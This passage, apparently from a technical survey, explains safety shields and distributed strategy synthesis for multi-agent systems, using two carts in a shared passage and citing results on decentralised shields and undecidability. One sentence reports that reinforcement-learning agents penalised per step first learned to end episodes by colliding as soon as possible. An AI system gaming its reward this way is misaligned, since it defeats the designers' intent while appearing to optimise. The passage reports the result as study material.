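In general, let d be the required lead, r the tolerance, x₁ drone 1's position and x̂₃ the estimate of drone 3's. The robustness of the original requirement, calculated from the estimate, is r² − (x₁ − x̂₃ − d)². Requiring it to be above zero is no longer enough. It must exceed

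r² − (r − δ)² = 2δr − δ²,

which is 1.75 in the example. The calculation works only if δ is smaller than r. With a possible error of 2 metres or more, no estimate could prove that drone 1 is within its tolerance, so the designer has to make δ small enough by the time the task's window opens.

Zaccherini and colleagues prove that their controller then satisfies the whole team's STL specification, under several conditions:

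- disturbances are bounded, and the initial estimates are within their bounds;
- the communication network is connected and does not change;
- the tasks are jointly achievable, with robustness functions of a suitable shape;
- no chain of task dependencies leads back to the agent where it began.

The last condition lets the proof start with agents whose tasks depend on no distant agent and work outwards, much as the cars' guarantees built on one another from the back of the line. The model sets no limit on the force an agent can apply, so a vehicle with a weak motor may not be able to follow the controller's commands.

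### Transitions missing from the model

All these guarantees require a model that contains every transition that can occur. Suppose the controller has correctly inferred that cart B is at R, and it sends cart A in while cart B waits. If cart B's brake fails, cart B can roll into cell 4 and then cell 3, where the controller can't observe it. If the model leaves out brake failures, the belief support is still {R}. Cart A meanwhile reaches cell 2, and nothing shows that the model is wrong until the carts crash. The same thing can happen if the model leaves out an action that another agent can take.

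Adding the missing transition restores safety, but cart A can then never enter the passage. A waiting cart B can always roll in, so the controller can never be sure that the passage will stay empty.

If a shield only has to avoid bad states, impossible transitions in its model are harmless because they only make it more cautious. Carr and colleagues show that a shield that must also keep a target within reach needs the exact set of possible transitions. If the model contains a route to the target that doesn't exist, the shield may let the agent into a dead end. The sensor model must also be correct. If the camera can miss a cart in cell 2, an empty picture does not rule out a cart there.

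LTLf synthesis accounts for every value of the hidden inputs, but only those inputs the designer included in the formula. Zaccherini and colleagues' observer works without knowing an agent's exact motion, but requires that motion to be continuous. If someone picks up drone 3 and puts it down 5 metres away between two readings, the error can immediately exceed δ, and meeting the tightened requirement no longer guarantees the original one.

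## Filtering actions when agents see different things

In the last examples, one controller tracked the belief support and commanded both carts. Now suppose that each cart has its own filter and the carts cannot communicate. At every step, each filter gives its cart a set of permitted actions based only on that cart's readings. The carts then choose independently, so every pair of permitted actions must be safe.

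### Safe pairs and separate choices

Suppose both carts are waiting at their ends of an empty passage, and neither can stop or reverse once inside. Three of the four pairs of actions are safe: (wait, wait), (enter, wait) and (wait, enter), with cart A's action first. A program that commands both carts can use any of the three. Separate filters cannot permit all three, because each filter would have to permit entering, and the carts could then choose (enter, enter).

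Let C be the set of safe joint actions and Uᵢ the set that agent i's filter permits. The filters are safe only if

U₁ × U₂ × … × Uₙ ⊆ C,

where the product on the left contains every combination of permitted actions. Each Uᵢ must also contain at least one action. Adalat and colleagues call such a product a *local action rectangle*. In a table with cart A's actions as rows and cart B's as columns, it is the block where the permitted rows and columns meet.

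For the carts, the largest safe products are {wait, enter} × {wait} and {wait} × {wait, enter}. Each contains two of the three safe pairs, and choosing between them means deciding which cart has right of way. The cautious filter described earlier forbids each cart from entering, which leaves only {wait} × {wait}.

### Computing the safe pairs

Before dividing up the safe joint actions, the designer has to find them. A *centralised shield* lists the safe joint actions for every state, and a standard procedure computes it:

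1. Mark every bad state as unsafe.
2. In each state, allow only the joint actions that cannot lead to an unsafe state.
3. Mark as unsafe any state that now has no allowed joint action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new state becomes unsafe.

If this procedure marks an initial state as unsafe, no shield exists. For the carts, the bad states are the crashes. On the first pass, the state with the carts in cells 2 and 3 becomes unsafe, because they can only swap cells. On the second pass, the state with the carts in cells 1 and 4 becomes unsafe too, because it leads to cells 2 and 3. On the third pass, (enter, enter) drops out of the set for two waiting carts, and nothing changes after that. The designer doesn't have to choose a horizon, because the procedure keeps working backwards until nothing changes.

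Direct use of a centralised shield requires communication. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), shields receive the agents' proposed actions and replace an unsafe combination with a safe one. A "factored" version divides the environment among several shields, each monitoring only the agents in its part. An agent trying to cross into another part may have to take a default action, "stay", instead.

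### Right of way under shared observations

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes the need for agents to communicate at run time when they all observe the same safety-relevant information. Each agent can then look up the same set of safe joint actions, so the designer only has to divide that set in advance.

One simple division picks a single safe joint action for each state and permits nothing else. This is safe, but it leaves the agents nothing to learn. Melcer and colleagues start from such a joint action and enlarge it:

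1. Permit each agent its own part of the chosen joint action.
2. Take an action that some agent does not yet have, and list all the new joint actions it would make possible.
3. Permit it if all of these are safe and every agent could still work out the shield's next internal state.
4. Continue until every action of every agent has had its turn.

For the waiting carts, the procedure might start from (wait, wait). Permitting cart A to enter adds only (enter, wait), which is safe. Permitting cart B to enter would then add both (wait, enter) and (enter, enter), so the procedure rejects it. Cart A therefore has right of way. If cart A learns to stay at its end, cart B has to stay at the other end forever.

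The condition about the shield's internal state matters when that state depends on what other agents did. Suppose several agents each control a water valve, and water sometimes fails to flow even through an open one. An agent that observes only the flow cannot tell whether another valve was open or closed. If the shield moves to a different internal state in each case, the agent no longer knows which state the shield is in.

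Melcer and colleagues tested the method on two tasks for pairs of agents with five actions each, which gives 25 joint actions. On grid maps where the agents had to swap places, the centralised shield allowed an average of 23.30 joint actions per shield state, and the separate filters allowed 22.07. In a task with momentum, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81. The separate filters removed only about 5% of the safe joint actions because, in most states, the agents are too far apart to collide and need no right of way.

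Agents with either kind of shield never broke the safety requirement. In the momentum task with random starting positions, unshielded agents that observed only their relative positions averaged 115.7 violations per 100 test episodes. They earned a reward of 33.2, compared with 80.5 for agents with separate shields. The shields could determine the agents' relative speed from successive positions, while the learned strategies used only the latest position.

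### When only one agent can tell the difference

The method no longer works if the agents observe different things, because they may disagree about which state they are in. Giving each agent its own belief support does not solve this, as Melcer (2025), *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, shows with four states, here called W, X, Y and Z. Agent 1's observation is consistent with W and Y. If the true state is W, agent 2 considers W and X possible, and if it is Y, agent 2 considers Y and Z possible. Agent 1 knows that the state is neither X nor Z. But agent 2 has to allow for what agent 1 would do in those states, so agent 1 must work out what it would believe in X or Z. That may bring in further states, and the reasoning soon becomes unmanageable.

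Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, avoid this regress by making all the choices before the run. For every state q, the designer picks a product U₁(q) × … × Uₙ(q) that lies inside the centralised shield's set for q. When agent i receives observation o, its filter permits

Dᵢ(o) = the intersection of Uᵢ(q) over all states q in which agent i may observe o.

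An action is permitted only if the chosen products permit it in every state that the agent cannot rule out from its observation. This is always safe, because intersecting the sets of actions permitted in those states can only remove actions, but it risks leaving the agent with no permitted action.

Their smallest example has two agents, each with actions a₀ and a₁. In one state the agents must choose the same action, and in the other they must choose different ones. Only agent 1 can tell which state they are in. Each state has two safe joint actions, and no product can contain both without also containing an unsafe one. The designer must therefore pick one joint action for each state, which gives four combinations:

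| Choice in the "match" state | Choice in the "differ" state | What agent 2 may do |
|---|---|---|
| (a₀, a₀) | (a₀, a₁) | nothing |
| (a₀, a₀) | (a₁, a₀) | a₀ |
| (a₁, a₁) | (a₀, a₁) | a₁ |
| (a₁, a₁) | (a₁, a₀) | nothing |

In the first row, agent 2 would need to play a₀ in one state and a₁ in the other, but it cannot tell the states apart. In the second row, agent 2 always plays a₀, and agent 1 uses its better information to choose the same action or a different one. Every choice in the table is safe in its own state, so the designer can recognise a bad combination only by considering both states together.

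A program that picks products arbitrarily will fail on this example half the time. Trying every combination is impractical for larger problems, since 100 states with two possible products each give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

### Making all the choices together

Melcer and colleagues give the problem to a SAT solver, a program that finds values that make a Boolean formula true or proves that none exist. They first list the largest safe products for each state. To do this, they start by permitting everything, and whenever a product contains an unsafe joint action, they replace it with smaller products that each withhold a different agent's part of that joint action. For the two waiting carts, removing (enter, enter) gives exactly the two right-of-way products. Smaller products are unnecessary because if some choice of products leaves every agent an action, enlarging those products cannot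 take that action away.

The formula has one variable for each pair of a state and a possible product, and one for each combination of agent, observation and action. It combines three kinds of constraint:

- For every state, the solver selects a product.
- If the selected product withholds an action from an agent, the agent may not take that action after any observation it could receive in that state.
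- After every observation, each agent has at least one permitted action.

In the match-or-differ example, suppose the solver permits agent 2 to play a₀. The second constraint rules out (a₁, a₁) in the "match" state and (a₀, a₁) in the "differ" state, since agent 2 does not play a₀ in either. The first constraint then forces the solver to select (a₀, a₀) and (a₁, a₀), which is the second row of the table.

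The solver can succeed and still leave the carts stuck. Suppose each cart knows only its own position and whether the next cell is free, and the wheels always grip. When cart A is at its end and cell 1 is free, cart B may be at its own end or in cell 2, 3 or 4. Cart A must wait if cart B is in any of those three cells, so the intersection leaves it only "wait". The same is true of cart B when cell 4 is free. If both carts start at their ends, they stay there forever. The formula is still satisfied, because each cart always has a permitted action.

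A less restrictive pair of filters lets cart A enter whenever it is at its end and never lets cart B enter. Cart B is never in the passage, so cart A has nothing to avoid. The method misses this solution because it requires safe choices in every state that the centralised shield can reach, including those with cart B in the passage. The method always stops, but it may report failure even when a suitable shield exists. No algorithm could avoid this in every case, because the general problem is undecidable.

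### Remembering the last few observations

If the solver finds no shield, or one that is too restrictive, Melcer and colleagues give the filters a short memory by treating an agent's last few observations as a single observation. They then run the same method again.

If each filter remembers one reading, the carts can start moving. A cart has no earlier reading at the start of a run, so its filter can distinguish the first step from all later ones. Both carts are at their ends on that step, and cart A's filter can permit it to enter. When cart A reaches cell 4, cart B detects it and may enter as cart A leaves. Likewise, cart A may enter again when it detects cart B in cell 1. The carts can therefore alternate forever, but the filters do not require them to. If cart B waits even once instead of entering, both carts end up at their ends, and neither may enter again.

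The largest experiments used a task called Flashlight. Two agents cross an open grid and can observe only the adjacent squares, unless one of them turns on a light that reveals everything within five units for one step. The light then takes several steps to recharge. Standing still counts as a violation, so the agents cannot stay safe by doing nothing. Neither the 2022 method nor an arbitrary choice of products gave a shield for this task, but the SAT solver found one. On a 6-by-6 grid with random starting positions, the average returns were:

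| Steps to recharge | No memory | One earlier observation | Two earlier observations | Centralised shield | No shield (violations per 100 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

Shielded agents had no violations, but shielding reduced their reward, and reduced it more when the light took longer to recharge. Agents with memory recovered much of the lost reward, because an agent that has just seen the other's position can rule out a collision for a short time after the light goes off.

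Adding memory requires much more computation. On this grid, the formula had about 15,000 variables without memory, 603,000 with one earlier observation and 25.8 million with two. Dividing the shield took under 0.1 seconds, 3 seconds and 273 seconds, respectively.

On a 10-by-10 grid with a recharge time of two steps, separate filters with one earlier observation earned an average return of 57.2, compared with 16.9 for the centralised shield. Melcer and colleagues suggest, for similar results in another task, that a centralised shield makes learning harder because its permissions depend partly on things the agent cannot observe, so they seem to the agent to change at random. A separate filter always permits the same actions after the same observations. With a recharge time of four steps, however, the centralised shield did far better, averaging 38.9 compared with −55.1 for the separate filters.

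The choice of products can also affect how well agents perform the task, even when every choice is safe. In a task where agents could observe each other only within two units, both the solver and an arbitrary choice produced shields. Melcer and colleagues say that only chance would make one perform better than the other. Yet on one map with fixed starting positions, the solver's shields averaged 48.5 and the arbitrary ones −2.4, with standard errors of about 8. The team varied the shields at random between runs but substituted a fixed shield when the arbitrary method failed, so many of the 50 runs may have shared one unlucky choice about which agent gives way.

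### Protocols for agents that observe nothing

Some problems require more memory than a few recent observations. If the carts are completely blind, their readings never change, so a filter that uses only the current reading permits the same actions at every step. To let both carts cross, it must permit each to enter, and then both may enter at step 1. Remembering the last two or three readings hardly helps, because after the first few steps that history is also the same at every step. The eight-step timetable solves the problem, but each cart has to remember which step it is on.

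Yang and Yoshida let the designer write such a protocol as a *shield process*, in a small formal language:

- S.P means that the next state must lie in the set S, after which the process continues as P.
- A guarded choice continues as one process if the current state is in a given set, and as another if it is not.
- μX.P defines a loop, in which X stands for a return to the beginning of P.
- *idle* ends the process successfully, and *fail* ends it unsuccessfully.

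The timetable is then μX.S₁.S₂.….S₈.X, where each set Sᵢ contains a single state. For example, in S₁ cart A is in cell 1 and cart B is at its end, and in S₅ cart B is in cell 4 and cart A is at its end.

A program turns the process into one filter for each agent:

1. It translates the process into an automaton that records how far the protocol has progressed.
2. It builds a *global Mealy machine*. A Mealy machine is a finite machine whose output depends on its current state and its latest input. This one takes the system's state as input, finds the joint actions that lead from every state it considers possible to the next permitted set, and outputs the largest product inside that set of joint actions.
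3. It builds a *local Mealy machine* for each agent, which takes only that agent's observations as input. This machine keeps track of all the global machine's states that are consistent with those observations and permits the actions that are allowed in all of them.

For blind carts, each local machine is a counter that runs from 1 to 8 and then restarts. Cart A may enter at step 1 and cart B at step 5.

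Yang and Yoshida's example has two blind agents on a small grid, each with a target. They argue that no filter based only on current observations can solve it. Standing still would avoid a collision, but neither agent would arrive. Their shield process lists three successive states, and in the last one both agents are on their targets. A check with PRISM, a program that computes probabilities for such models, confirmed that the agents could not collide or run out of permitted actions, whichever permitted actions they chose.

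### Safe but idle

Yang and Yoshida's comparison of a cautious and a permissive shield, described earlier, used two processes that differ only in how they branch. The cautious process repeatedly requires the next state to be safe. It has no branches to separate one situation from another, so an action must be safe in every state that is still possible, and often the only such action is to stay put. The permissive process has a separate branch for each combination of observations the agents might receive, so a danger in one situation doesn't restrict the agents in another.

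The same test, with agents that move at random, also covered other observation radii and teams of three. With a radius of 0, an agent cannot observe its surroundings. The figures are percentages of runs:

| Agents | Radius | Shield | Collision | No permitted action | All arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | none | 72.7 | 0 | 27.3 |
| 2 | 2 | cautious | 0 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 2 | permissive | 0 | 0 | 92.9 |
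| 2 | 0 | cautious | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0 | permissive | 0 | 32.5 | 29.5 |
| 3 | any | none | 96.9 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2 | cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2 | permissive | 0 | 2.2 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 1 | permissive | 0 | 41.4 | 25.6 |

Agents can satisfy "never collide" by standing still, and under the cautious shield the two agents arrived less often than agents with no shield. In a separate test on three-by-three grids, Yang and Yoshida found that even after training, strategies under the cautious shield did only slightly better than random ones, because a strategy cannot use moves that the shield forbids.

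Sometimes the task requires one agent to rely on another. In one of Adalat and colleagues' test problems, two agents stand on pressure plates that hold doors open while a third runs through. To keep the runner safe even if either helper leaves, a filter must keep it out of the doorways. The runner can pass only if the helpers guarantee that they will stay, which calls for assume-guarantee contracts like those of Brorholt and colleagues.

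Penalties can have a similar effect without any filter. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025) trained agents to cook together in a cramped kitchen. With a large penalty for collisions, the agents failed to learn a useful strategy and became, in the paper's words, "afraid" to move at all. On a grid map, where agents lost a point for each step and a collision ended the episode, unshielded agents first learned to collide as soon as possible.

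Their own method learns the filters from experience, without a model of the environment. The number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero during training, and in the kitchen the agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded ones. However, the drop to zero was measured, not proved, and the method requires every agent to observe the full state.

### When no action is left

The permissive shield has a different weakness, in that it sometimes cannot give an agent any action that is sure to be safe. Yang and Yoshida call this *shield failure*, and it occurred in 32.5 per cent of runs with two agents and a radius of 0. The agent still has to do something, and even staying where it is may be unsafe if another agent is about to move into its cell. The guarantee therefore covers these runs only up to the failure, although the table shows no collisions. With three agents, improving the sensors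 by increasing the radius from 1 to 2 cut failures from 41.4 to 2.2 per cent.

Some of these failures may be avoidable. The global machine selects the largest product for each set of joint actions separately, without checking whether the choices together leave every agent an action after each observation. In the match-or-differ example, all the safe products are the same size, so this rule could select a combination that leaves agent 2 with no action after some observation. Yang and Yoshida suggest, as future work, a SAT-based method for making these choices.

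The two approaches also differ in when the problem appears. Melcer and colleagues require a permitted action after every observation, so the designer learns before the run that a combination is unsolvable, and gets no shield. Yang and Yoshida's filters can leave no permitted action partway through a run. A designer who uses them should first have PRISM compute the maximum probability of failure, and rely on the filters for the whole run only if that probability is zero.

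### Every agent has to obey its filter

All these filters depend on every agent taking only its permitted actions. Melcer writes that the joint behaviour is safe "as long as each agent acts according to its own shield". A filter does not need this condition if it permits only actions that are safe whatever the other agents do. The filters in this section permit more actions because each one relies on the others to block certain actions.

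The filters also depend on the model used to build them, so a bug in the model carries over to every agent's filter. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones.

In the match-or-differ example, agent 2 must always play a₀. If it plays a₁ even once, the result is unsafe in both states, even if agent 1 has followed its filter exactly. Similarly, in the blind carts example, if cart B enters at step 4 instead of step 5, it drives into cell 4 while cart A is there, and cart A's filter has no reading that could reveal the danger.

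## When no general method can find a joint strategy

The SAT-based method for building separate filters always stops, but it can miss a shield that exists. No algorithm can always stop and also find a shield whenever there is one, because the general problem is undecidable. How much this matters to a designer depends on which problem is undecidable and what would make it solvable.

### What exactly is undecidable

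Suppose two agents share a goal. At every step, each agent receives an input and chooses an output, both from finite sets. Its choice may depend on all its inputs so far, so its memory is unlimited. Neither agent sees the other's inputs. The problem is then:

Given an LTL formula φ about the inputs and outputs, do strategies f₁ and f₂ exist such that every run satisfies φ, whatever inputs the environment sends?

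Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every specification φ, whether agents with partial observability have a joint strategy that guarantees φ. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard, 2015) traces a similar result for games back to Peterson and Reif in 1979.

A single agent with hidden inputs avoids this difficulty because it can track its belief support, the set of states the system might be in, and a finite system has only finitely many such sets. With two agents, each may also need to track what the other knows, what the other knows about what it knows, and so on. Over an endless run, these layers of knowledge may have no finite summary.

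### A computation disguised as a task for two carts

The proof turns a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape, into a coordination task. A *configuration* is a snapshot of the machine's tape, its position on the tape and its internal state, written as a finite string of symbols. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it eventually halts.

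Here is a simplified version of the argument. Give each cart a display that shows one symbol per step, and a private button that the environment presses from time to time. The environment waits until both displays are blank before it presses again. The formula requires the following:

1. After its first press, each cart displays the machine's starting configuration.
2. After every press, a cart displays a finite string and then goes blank.
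3. If both carts receive all their presses at the same times, their displays always match.
4. If cart A receives one press on its own first, and the carts receive all later presses together, then cart A always displays the configuration that comes straight after the one on cart B's display.
5. Neither cart ever displays a configuration in which the machine has halted.

LTL can express these rules. Successive configurations differ only around the machine's position on the tape, so the formula can compare two displays a few symbols at a time.

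After its second press, cart A cannot tell whether cart B has had one press or two. If cart B has had one, it is displaying configuration 1, so rule 4 requires cart A to display configuration 2. Since cart A cannot distinguish the two cases, it must display configuration 2 in both. If cart B has had two presses, at the same times as cart A, rule 3 requires cart B to display configuration 2 as well. The same reasoning forces configuration 3 after the third press, and so on.

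The carts can therefore satisfy the formula only by displaying the machine's real computation, which satisfies rule 5 only if the machine never halts. If it never halts, each cart can count its presses and work out the right configuration. A joint strategy therefore exists exactly when the machine runs forever, so an algorithm that could always decide whether a joint strategy exists would also solve the halting problem.

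If the machine keeps filling its tape, the carts need unlimited memory, because a cart with finite memory can display only finitely many different strings before going blank. But the problem remains undecidable even if we allow only finite-memory strategies with no preset limit on memory size.

### Information forks

The proof relied on each cart's uncertainty about the other's button. Finkbeiner and Schewe turned this observation into a complete criterion in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (2005). Their criterion applies to an *architecture*, which lists the variables each process reads and writes.

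An architecture has an *information fork* if two processes, p and p′, can each receive information from the environment that is hidden from the other. In the formal definition given by Jacobs, Tentrup and Zimmermann (2017) in *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics*, the information starts at the environment and may pass through other processes, on variables that neither p nor p′ reads. It then reaches p on a variable that p′ does not read, and p′ on a variable that p does not read.

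| Architecture | Cart A reads | Cart B reads | Fork? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensors | a | b | yes |
| Pipeline | a | only what cart A writes | no |
| Nested sensors | a and b | b | no |
| Separate sensors and a two-way radio | a and cart B's messages | b and cart A's messages | yes |

If all processes act in step, synthesis from LTL is decidable if and only if the architecture has no fork. With n processes and v variables, a program can check for forks in time proportional to n²v. If a scheduler decides which process acts when, synthesis is undecidable for any architecture with more than one process to design.

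A radio does not remove the fork, even though the carts could use it to tell each other everything, because the formula may mention the messages. *Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* (2020) points out that such a formula can break a communication link, for example by requiring every message to be the same, which leaves the carts unable to communicate. Some further architectures become decidable if formulas may mention only the system's external inputs and outputs, because the processes can then use their channels to share information.

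Simpler formulas can also make synthesis decidable. Suppose the only temporal operators are "next" and a single "always", and no two processes share an input from the environment. Synthesis is then decidable when every process is connected only to the environment, even though this architecture has forks. But it becomes undecidable if a third process receives the combined inputs of two others.

### Why ordered information helps

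In the table's two architectures without a fork, cart A can work out everything cart B knows. Cart A knows cart B's inputs and strategy, so it can predict what cart B will do. Cart B still has to choose actions that work in every situation it considers possible.

This lets an algorithm handle the agents one at a time. It first solves the problem as if the best-informed agent chose everyone's actions. It then discards solutions in which the next agent's actions depend on something that agent cannot know, and continues down the order. The problem is therefore decidable, but each further agent can add another exponential to the running time. Peterson and Reif proved that this growth is unavoidable, so the problem can still be infeasible in practice for a handful of agents.

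Berwanger and colleagues extend this result in three steps. For a history π, let Pⁱ(π) be the set of histories that agent i cannot distinguish from π. Agent i is at least as well informed as agent j if Pⁱ(π) ⊆ Pʲ(π), since i can then rule out every history that j can.

- **Memory counts.** Agent i need not observe agent j's readings directly, as long as it can infer them from its own past readings.
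- **The order may change.** At every point in the run, the agents' sets must be ordered by inclusion, but different agents may come first at different times.
- **The order may lapse.** It is enough for the sets to be ordered infinitely often along every run, provided that the specification depends only on things every agent can observe.

Suppose cart A learns the colour of a signal at step 1. At step 2, cart B learns that colour and the colour of a second signal. At step 3, cart A learns the second colour and a third one. The carts take turns being better informed, but at every step the better-informed cart knows everything the other knows.

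In all three cases, a finite-memory solution exists whenever any solution does, and an algorithm can find it. Checking whether a system meets one of these conditions takes little computation compared with solving the synthesis problem.

### Messages that carry everything

A fixed number of possible messages limits how much an agent can pass on in one step. Distributed-computing theory often removes this limit by letting each message contain everything the sender knows. If an observer records one bit per step for 100 steps and then makes contact, the receiver can learn at once which of 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories occurred. Berwanger, Doyen and Soullard (2023) prove in *Synthesising Full-Information Protocols* that synthesis is still decidable under such communication if only one agent acts and the others just observe and report. However, each extra observer adds another exponential to the complexity.

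Synthesis can be undecidable even when agents share everything they know whenever they synchronise. *Distributed Asynchronous Games with Causal Memory Are Undecidable* proves this for six asynchronous processes, although the winning condition is defined separately for each process.

*Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) settles a case with only two processes, which we can take to be the two carts. In every round, each cart truthfully sends the other its complete history by radio, and at least one of the two messages arrives.

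This problem is decidable if both carts learn at once which messages arrived. *Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links*, by Bérard, Bollig and colleagues, makes this assumption. For a guarantee that a finite automaton can describe, synthesis is then decidable exactly when there is a fixed limit on the number of consecutive rounds in which no message arrives. This problem meets that condition because at least one message arrives every round.

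Bollig and colleagues prove that synthesis is undecidable without that assumption, even though at least one message always arrives and the messages are complete. The result still holds for safety formulas and for carts with no sensors.

### A chain of doubts

The proof starts from what a cart can infer about its own message. If cart A hears nothing, it knows that its message arrived, because at least one message did. But if cart A hears from cart B, it cannot tell whether its own message also arrived. After one round, the possible situations therefore form a chain:

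A heard nothing — B heard A — A heard B — B heard nothing

Each dash is a link in the chain and represents one delivery outcome: only A's message arrived, both arrived, or only B's arrived. For any two neighbouring outcomes, one of the carts cannot tell them apart. Each further round splits every link into three, so after r rounds the chain has 3ʳ links, one for every possible delivery history.

Bollig and colleagues use this chain to run a *counter machine*. This is a simple program that can add one to a counter, subtract one and test for zero. With two counters, its halting problem is undecidable. The carts' outputs mark some of the links, and a counter with value c corresponds to marking a fraction 3⁻ᶜ of them:

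| Round | Links in the chain | Marked links | Fraction | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, after adding one | 9 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3, after adding one | 27 | 3 | 1/9 | 2 |
| 4, after subtracting one | 81 | 27 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each cart has only finitely many possible outputs, so a single output can't represent every value of an unlimited counter. The marks instead encode its value across all the runs that might have happened.

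An LTL formula applies to one run at a time, so it can check only one link and the outputs of the two carts at its ends. But a cart must give the same output in situations it cannot tell apart, so neighbouring links share an output. For example, if the formula requires the two carts to always agree on the program's current instruction, the whole chain must agree on it.

Subtraction requires nine new marked links for every old one, but each link has only three successors. The outputs therefore also include a running balance between 0 and 8, which passes surpluses and shortfalls along the chain. The formula checks the balance link by link and requires it to be zero at both ends. The carts can satisfy the whole formula exactly when the program never halts.

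### Which delivery guarantees are enough

A stronger guarantee about the radio can make the problem decidable. Let H be the set of infinite delivery histories that the guarantee allows, which the literature calls a *message adversary*. For every H that a finite automaton can recognise, including every H that LTL can describe, Bollig and colleagues prove that synthesis is decidable if and only if:

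for every finite delivery history h, there is a finite continuation k such that h followed by k cannot occur under H.

They state the same criterion geometrically. Lay the chain along the interval from 0 to 1, and divide every link into three equal parts in each round. An infinite delivery history then narrows down to a single point. If π(H) is the set of points for the histories in H, synthesis is decidable exactly when

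π(H) is *nowhere dense* in [0, 1],

which means that every interval, however short, contains a smaller interval with no points of π(H) in it. Each gap breaks the chain, so the pieces cannot grow without limit and hold an unlimited counter.

For example, suppose the radio guarantees that both messages arrive at least once in any D consecutive rounds. After any history, D more rounds in which only cart A's message arrives would break the guarantee. This continuation serves as k, so synthesis is decidable for every fixed D. With D = 2, the guarantee leaves the following histories:

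| Rounds | All delivery histories | Histories allowed when D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 11 |
| 4 | 81 | 21 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,365 |

In any D rounds, each cart receives the other's complete history at least once. Both therefore know everything that happened up to D rounds ago, and their information can differ only about the rounds since then. Neither has to be better informed than the other at any given moment.

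Synthesis becomes undecidable if the guarantee is weakened to "both messages arrive infinitely often". The next successful exchange may always come later, so any finite history can still occur and no suitable k exists. Even "from some round on, both messages always arrive" is too weak, because it rules out no finite history. A safety formula that fails does so after finitely many rounds, so a strategy must satisfy it on every finite history the guarantee allows.

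### The link to consensus

In the *consensus* problem, two processes each propose a value, and both must eventually settle permanently on the same proposal. Bollig and colleagues prove that their criterion holds exactly when consensus is *repeatedly solvable in bounded time*, meaning that after any possible delivery history, the processes can start again with new proposals and agree within a fixed number of rounds.

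In the example, both carts learn each other's proposal within D rounds, so they can always adopt cart A's by then. If they were guaranteed only infinitely many exchanges, they could still adopt cart A's proposal after the first exchange they both know about, but they couldn't guarantee doing so by any fixed deadline.

Consensus helps synthesis by letting the processes agree on one whose message got through during the last D rounds. They then share that process's earlier view of the run. This limits how far their uncertainty can spread, so the synthesis algorithm can work with pieces of bounded size. The algorithm constructs the strategies when they exist, though they may not be finite-memory.

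Even the decidable cases can take extremely long to solve. For a fixed guarantee, Bollig and colleagues' upper bound on the running time is quadruply exponential, and even with perfect communication the problem requires doubly exponential time in the worst case. They conjecture that the link to consensus also holds for larger systems. The general criterion for two processes is still open if both messages may be lost in the same round.

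Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified both main theorems: undecidability when one message always arrives, and the general criterion. It has also verified the equivalence with repeated consensus, the test using h and k, and the correctness of the decision procedure, but not the time bounds or the conjecture. The paper credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the first undecidability proof, after weeks of prompting, and the human researchers with the general criterion and its link to consensus. AI systems also wrote the formal versions, which Bollig and colleagues present as a supplement to the written proofs.

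### Undecidable and expensive problems

Limiting each controller's memory makes the search finite. Suppose each cart has a sensor with two readings, a choice of two actions and a controller with m memory states. A controller assigns an action to each state and a next state to each combination of state and reading, so there are 2ᵐ × m²ᵐ possible controllers. For m = 8, that is about 7 × 10¹⁶ controllers per cart, or 5 × 10³³ pairs. A program could in principle check every pair, so the problem is decidable, but checking them one by one is impractical.

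*Bounded synthesis* fixes the size of the controllers, writes the requirements as constraints, and uses a solver to look for controllers that satisfy them. If none exist, it increases the size and tries again. The eight-step timetable for blind carts needs only an eight-state counter in each cart, so this search would find a solution by the time it reached that size.

If a finite-memory solution exists, the search eventually finds one. Otherwise, as Jacobs and colleagues explain, it runs forever, unless the designer has a proven limit on the size of the smallest solution. Finding no solution with eight states does not rule out one with nine, or one that uses unlimited memory, such as the strategy that displays an ever-growing computation.

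A limit on the length of the run also makes the search finite. With two possible readings per step, a cart that makes ten decisions can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different histories of readings. If it has two actions, it has 2¹⁰²³, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible plans. Planning for a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is *NEXP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. A ten-step plan also guarantees nothing after the tenth step unless it meets an end condition like those for receding-horizon planning.

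These are worst cases, and many practical problems have structure that makes them easier. In cooperative navigation, for instance, robots usually affect each other only when they are close together. The *locally interdependent multi-agent Markov decision process* models this, along with a limit on how far each agent can see. For such systems, researchers have found explicit formulas for policies that can be computed without searching through all joint plans. The gap between these policies and the best possible ones shrinks exponentially as the agents see farther.

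In simulations with a short, fixed range, however, the original policies often got stuck, an effect known as "penalty jittering". A larger class of policies, published in 2025, resolves the jittering by letting agents remember others that have moved out of sight. In some circumstances, the agents provably perform as well as if they could see everything. These results concern total reward, so they do not by themselves guarantee that a temporal-logic formula holds on every run.

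### Guarantees for a particular system

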